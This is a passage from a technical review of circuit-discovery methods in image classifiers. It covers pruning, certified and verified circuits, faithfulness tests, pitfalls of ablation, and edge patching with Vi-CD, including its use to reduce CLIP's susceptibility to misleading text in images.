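| Andrade and Konkle | One class score and images of the class | Gradients go backwards from the class score, then pruning starts with the fully connected layers | Concepts that don't affect that class |

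Pruning finds the parts of the network that produce a response, and it is the only one of these methods designed to keep enough of the network to reproduce that response. This makes it the better choice for explaining a particular filter, provided that the circuit ends up small enough to read. A forward search is better suited to finding out how later layers use a feature.

All of these methods also depend on the example images. Rajaram's group lists the need for a well-defined set of images as a limitation on their poster for *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note that swapping a few images for equally good ones can change a circuit unpredictably. To address this, they repeat the search 1,000 times, each time leaving out about 60 per cent of the images at random, and keep only the filters that nearly every search selects.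 With their standard settings, this guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one image would not change the circuit.

In ResNet-101, these circuits used 34 per cent of the filters and recognised 95 per cent of the images in their class. Ordinary circuits used 70 per cent and recognised 83 per cent, and the full network recognised 78 per cent. The smaller size is useful, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100 per cent.

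## Testing whether an edge reflects what the network computes

An edge between two filters represents a claim that the lower filter affects the upper one. Many tests of this claim set the lower filter to zero, which cuts every edge that leaves it, so they show how much the filter matters but not which of its connections matter. To test a single edge, researchers have to block the lower filter's signal to one upper filter and leave its signals to the others intact.

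### What the common tests can show

| Test | What a good result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit | The response depends on something in the circuit | Whether the circuit could produce the response alone |
| Keep only the circuit | The circuit can produce the response | Whether the intact network produces it that way |
| Deletion and insertion curves | The scores rank influential edges first | Whether edges with low scores matter in combination |
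| Compare with random circuits of equal size | The choice of edges matters, not just their number | Whether a simple rule would choose equally well |
| Ask people to rate the graph | People find the graph sensible | Whether the network uses its connections |

A circuit can pass one of the first two tests and fail the other. If a signal passes through three filters in a row, removing the middle filter destroys the response, but that filter can't produce the response alone. If two filters do the same job, either can produce the response alone, so removing just one doesn't destroy it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of language models, measures both properties under the names necessity and sufficiency. It also reports the share of the network's edges in each circuit, because a circuit containing the entire network would pass both tests.

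Researchers produce a deletion curve by removing edges in order of their scores, highest first, and recording the output after each removal. They produce an insertion curve by starting with every edge removed and recording the output as they put the edges back in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

More than one area can summarise such a curve in a single number. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for language models, measures faithfulness as a circuit grows, with 1 as the target, and reports both the area under the curve and the area between the curve and 1. A circuit that outperforms the full network improves the first number but worsens the second.

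Anani and colleagues tested their certified circuits on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers get them wrong. The ResNet-101 circuits recognised 94 per cent of the images in their class, while the full network recognised 7 per cent. The circuits' outputs must therefore have differed from the network's on at least 87 per cent of these images. The circuits may be useful classifiers, but they don't reproduce what the network computes on these photographs.

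Random circuits provide a baseline for all these scores. According to *MechRL* (2026), they check that it matters which edges a circuit contains, not just how many. The baseline isn't always zero, and random circuits in *Query Circuits* (2025) scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two question-answering benchmarks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beats all of its random sets. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because most randomly chosen edges probably do little for a given input.

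### Why human agreement isn't enough

People who rate an edge from "fin" to "fish" can't see the network's calculations, so they compare the edge with what they know about fish. Suppose a network recognises tench mainly by the hands of the anglers holding them. A graph that linked fins and scales to "tench" would be wrong about this network, but people would probably prefer it to a correct graph that linked fingers to "tench". The survey by Kwon and colleagues is therefore good evidence that their circuits are readable, but almost no evidence that the circuits reflect what the network computes.

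Human judgements can still be useful in a test if there is a correct answer to check them against. Achtibat's group knew which network in their study relied on the black border, so they could mark each participant's judgement right or wrong. Researchers could test edges in a similar way by showing people a graph, asking them to predict the effect of cutting a particular edge, and then cutting it to check their predictions.

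### How ablation can mislead

Ablation changes the network, so the result may describe how the damaged network behaves rather than the original. Setting a filter's output to zero can give later layers inputs that never occurred in training. After a ReLU, zero is a normal value for filters that seldom respond, such as curve detectors, but an unusual one for a filter that responds to almost every image. Zeroing hundreds of filters together can also produce a combination of activations that no photograph would.

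Replacing a filter's response with its average can create a combination of responses that no input produces. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint responses always lie on a circle, so their average is at the centre, where no real response lies. Resampling instead uses the filter's response to a different input. Each response is then realistic, but the combination of responses from two inputs may not be.

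The choice of replacement for removed signals can change which circuit looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits in language models and counted how often the usual faithfulness score favoured the circuit that performed worse on new inputs. On most tasks, performing well meant giving the same answers as the full model, but on a task about comparing years, it meant completing a range of years with a later year than the first. On the years task, the score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4 per cent of pairs with resampling and 53.4 per cent with zeros. On another task, averages misranked a reference circuit against its alternatives far more often than zeros did. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 persistent cases.

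The measure of performance also relied on resampling, which favours resampling in the comparison. Even so, the resampling score misranked 13 to 24 per cent of the pairs of circuits produced by four automatic search methods. A better search can't fix this, because it would find the better circuit and then reject it for its worse score.

Convolutional networks provide similar evidence. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched three small image networks for circuits of filters, replacing everything outside the circuit with zeros or averages. They then let the outside responses take any value the network could produce for slightly altered images. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits kept the output within the permitted error. Many circuits therefore worked with the replacement values used to find them but not with other plausible ones.

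Redundancy causes a different error. If two filters, $a$ and $b$, are backups for each other, removing either leaves a later filter's response at 1, so both score zero. The result is different if both start at zero and we restore one of them:

| Change | Effect of $a$ | Effect of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the intact network | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Restore it when both are at zero | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
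| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A part's Shapley value is its effect on the response, averaged over every combination of the other parts. These values add up to the full response. Liu and colleagues point out that with $k$ paths, computing them requires measuring each path in $2^{k-1}$ combinations. For 20 paths, that is 524,288 combinations per path.

Mueller suggests a remedy that takes less computation: removing a filter's response when it is active, and also injecting a strong response when it is inactive. He concedes that nobody had shown such complete redundancy in a large language model. Several causes of the same response usually add up, in which case each has some measurable effect.

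Compensation can hide a filter's effect even when that filter produces the entire output. Suppose a filter's activation is $a = 1$, a later filter computes $b = \text{ReLU}(1 - a) = 0$, and the output is $a + b = 1$. Removing $a$ raises $b$ to 1, so the output stays at 1. If we also hold $b$ at 0, the output falls to 0. Liu and colleagues cite the same effect in language models, where removing one attention head often causes others to compensate.

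One-at-a-time removal can also make parts look essential when they aren't. Hadad and colleagues give a toy circuit that uses exclusive or, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. One node carries the correct answer, and two others carry identical signals that cancel. Removing either of the identical nodes breaks the circuit because nothing cancels the other's signal, but the circuit still works if both are removed, leaving only the node with the correct answer.

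Even if every edge on a path through a cross-layer graph is valid, the first node may not affect the last, so testing each edge separately doesn't test the path. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosophy of causation, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

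### Patching single edges with Vi-CD

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues tested individual edges. Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), relies on activation patching, which replaces part of the network's signal for one image with the corresponding signal for another. All their experiments used vision transformers, not convolutional networks.

The other image is a corrupted copy of the original. A segmentation step cuts out the object, and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible background. The replacement signals therefore come from an image that is close to a real photograph.

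In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running sum that later components read. The input to component $v$ is thus a sum of contributions $r_u$ from earlier components $u$. Vi-CD uses the contributions from the original image $x$ along edges in the circuit, and those from the corrupted image $\tilde{x}$ along all other edges:

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \left[ m_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - m_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \right]$$

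Here $m_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The same component can send its original signal to one later component and its corrupted signal to another, so this tests individual edges.

For example, suppose components A, B and C contribute 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a zebra, but 1, 2 and 0 when the zebra is removed. The intact input is the sum of the first three values, 7. Keeping only the edge from A means using the values without the zebra for B and C, which gives 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. Removing the edge from B doesn't change the input, because B contributes 2 with or without the zebra.

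The circuit therefore explains the difference the object makes and omits the background. Żukowska's group wants this because it keeps accidental background cues out of the circuit, but it also makes the method poor at revealing that a network depends on the background. If a network recognised tench by the anglers' hands, the hands would still be there after the fish was removed from the image, and the edges carrying that evidence would look unnecessary.

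On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD found circuits that kept nearly all of the accuracy on their class with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges. Integrated gradients needed about ten times as many edges to reach similar accuracy, and a simpler gradient score did little better than random pruning. The accuracy covers only images of the circuit's own class, so it doesn't include cases where the circuit wrongly assigns other images to that class.

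The researchers then used circuits to make CLIP less susceptible to misleading text in images. They estimated how the text changed the signals in the circuit and subtracted that change. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent. Because they had chosen the strength of the correction to reduce the success rate by about 90 per cent, the effect on accuracy is more informative. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent with the correction for large text, but from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent with the correction for text around the image's border. Correcting the same number of edges outside the circuit didn't reduce the attacks' success rate until the model's accuracy had fallen badly.

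Another experiment shows why such controls are necessary. CLIP matched photographs with captions, some of which had words for weapons added. It ranked a manipulated caption highly for 11.7 per cent of the photographs. Correcting a weapon circuit lowered this to about 5 per cent, but correcting random edges also lowered it, to about 9 per cent. Correcting almost any edges would therefore have produced roughly two fifths of the improvement.

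Vi-CD also doesn't return the same circuit on every run. The researchers repeated the search 20 times per class, using a different sample of 128 images each time. The number of edges shared by two circuits, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was typically 0.6 to 0.8. They attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. Some of the differences are probably sampling noise, since the overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 to 128 images.

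### Applying edge patching to convolutional networks

The corrupted images would work for any image classifier, and the patching formula carries over almost unchanged. A filter's response before the ReLU is a sum with one term per lower filter, so we can replace the lower feature map in a single term:

$$Y_j = \sum_i \left[ m_{ij} X_i + (1 - m_{ij}) \tilde{X}_i \right] * K_{j,i}$$

Patching a single edge leaves the lower filter's other edges unchanged and avoids replacing activations with zeros. Skip connections in a ResNet are also sums, so researchers could patch them separately too.

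Vi-CD's search would be much harder to transfer to a convolutional network. It tests every edge at least once. Merging some edges keeps the number to about 2,000 in a standard 12-layer vision transformer, but VGG-16 has about 1.6 million pairs of filters in neighbouring layers. A search could rank the pairs with a gradient score and test only the highest-ranked, but it would miss any edge that the score wrongly ranked low.

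Checking a finished graph would be much easier. A published graph for one image often has only a few dozen edges, so patching each of them, and then each complete path, would take little computing time. These tests would catch false edges but not missing ones.

### Stable circuits and verified circuits

To make circuits less dependent on the example images, Anani's group uses a form of randomised smoothing, a technique for proving that small changes can't alter a decision. The method searches for circuits on random subsets of the images and certifies a filter if its selection rate, the share of searches that select it, is high enough.

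Each subset omits any given image with a probability of 0.6. Suppose someone adds one image to the set. At least 60 per cent of the subsets don't contain it, so their circuits are unaffected. A filter's selection rate can therefore fall by at most 0.4. If it was above 0.95, it stays above 0.55, which is still a majority. With two added images, only 0.6² = 36 per cent of subsets are sure to be unaffected, and the majority could change. In general, the guarantee covers $r$ changes as long as

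$$\tau - (1 - q^r) \ge 0.5$$

where $\tau$ is the required selection rate and $q$ is the probability of omitting an image. For 0.95 and 0.6, the left side is 0.55 for one change and 0.31 for two, so the guarantee covers only one.

As printed, the theorem guarantees that a certified decision stays the same after the change, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. A filter whose rate fell from 0.96 to 0.56 would keep its majority but miss the 0.95 threshold, so a new run would leave it out. In practice, circuits from repeated runs on the same images shared 97 per cent of their filters on average.

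Anani's group tested the method on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a vision transformer and the language model GPT-2 Small. The vision transformer gained at most about two percentage points in accuracy. On ResNet-101, searching 1,000 subsets took only 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 seconds for an ordinary search, because the program calculates each image's scores only once. Stronger guarantees require more images. A guarantee that covers 59 changes requires leaving 99 per cent of the images out of each subset, which worked well with 1,000 images per class but poorly with 50.

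For the ResNets, the certificate covers filters at the ends of the four main blocks, but not the edges between them. The method includes every connection between two certified filters. Stability also does not establish faithfulness. In the circuit for "digital watch", certification kept filters for watch faces and dropped some for hands and wrists. The network may well use the wrist filters, but only for photographs of watches being worn. Conversely, if nearly every tench in the example images is in someone's hands, a filter for hands could easily pass certification.

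Hadad's group instead guarantees that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every image within a small range of pixel changes. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network and use a verification program to prove this. Circuits found by ordinary sampling met this standard in only 10 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the network. The verified circuits always met it and were only slightly larger.

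Verification requires much more computation than Anani's method. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, a verified search took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. A search that allowed for changes outside the circuit took 90 minutes. Current verification programs can't handle networks as large as those usually trained on ImageNet.

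### Networks with known circuits

The most direct test would be to run a method on a network whose circuit is already known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make such a network. Researchers can translate a simple program directly into weights, or train an ordinary network so that it must follow a chosen explanation.

*MIB* includes a language model trained to contain a known circuit for identifying who receives something in a sentence, so the benchmark can measure how often a method scores a true edge above a false one. Geng's group used ten such models from another collection, InterpBench.

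No equivalent benchmark for convolutional networks seems to exist. CatFish, the dataset of paired photographs made by Rajaram's group, determines which concepts a network has to recognise but not which filters and edges it uses. The curve detectors that Olah built by hand come closer, because he chose every weight to follow a known algorithm. Running the cross-layer methods on that small network would show which of them recover its edges, though those methods might still fail on the more tangled circuits in trained networks.
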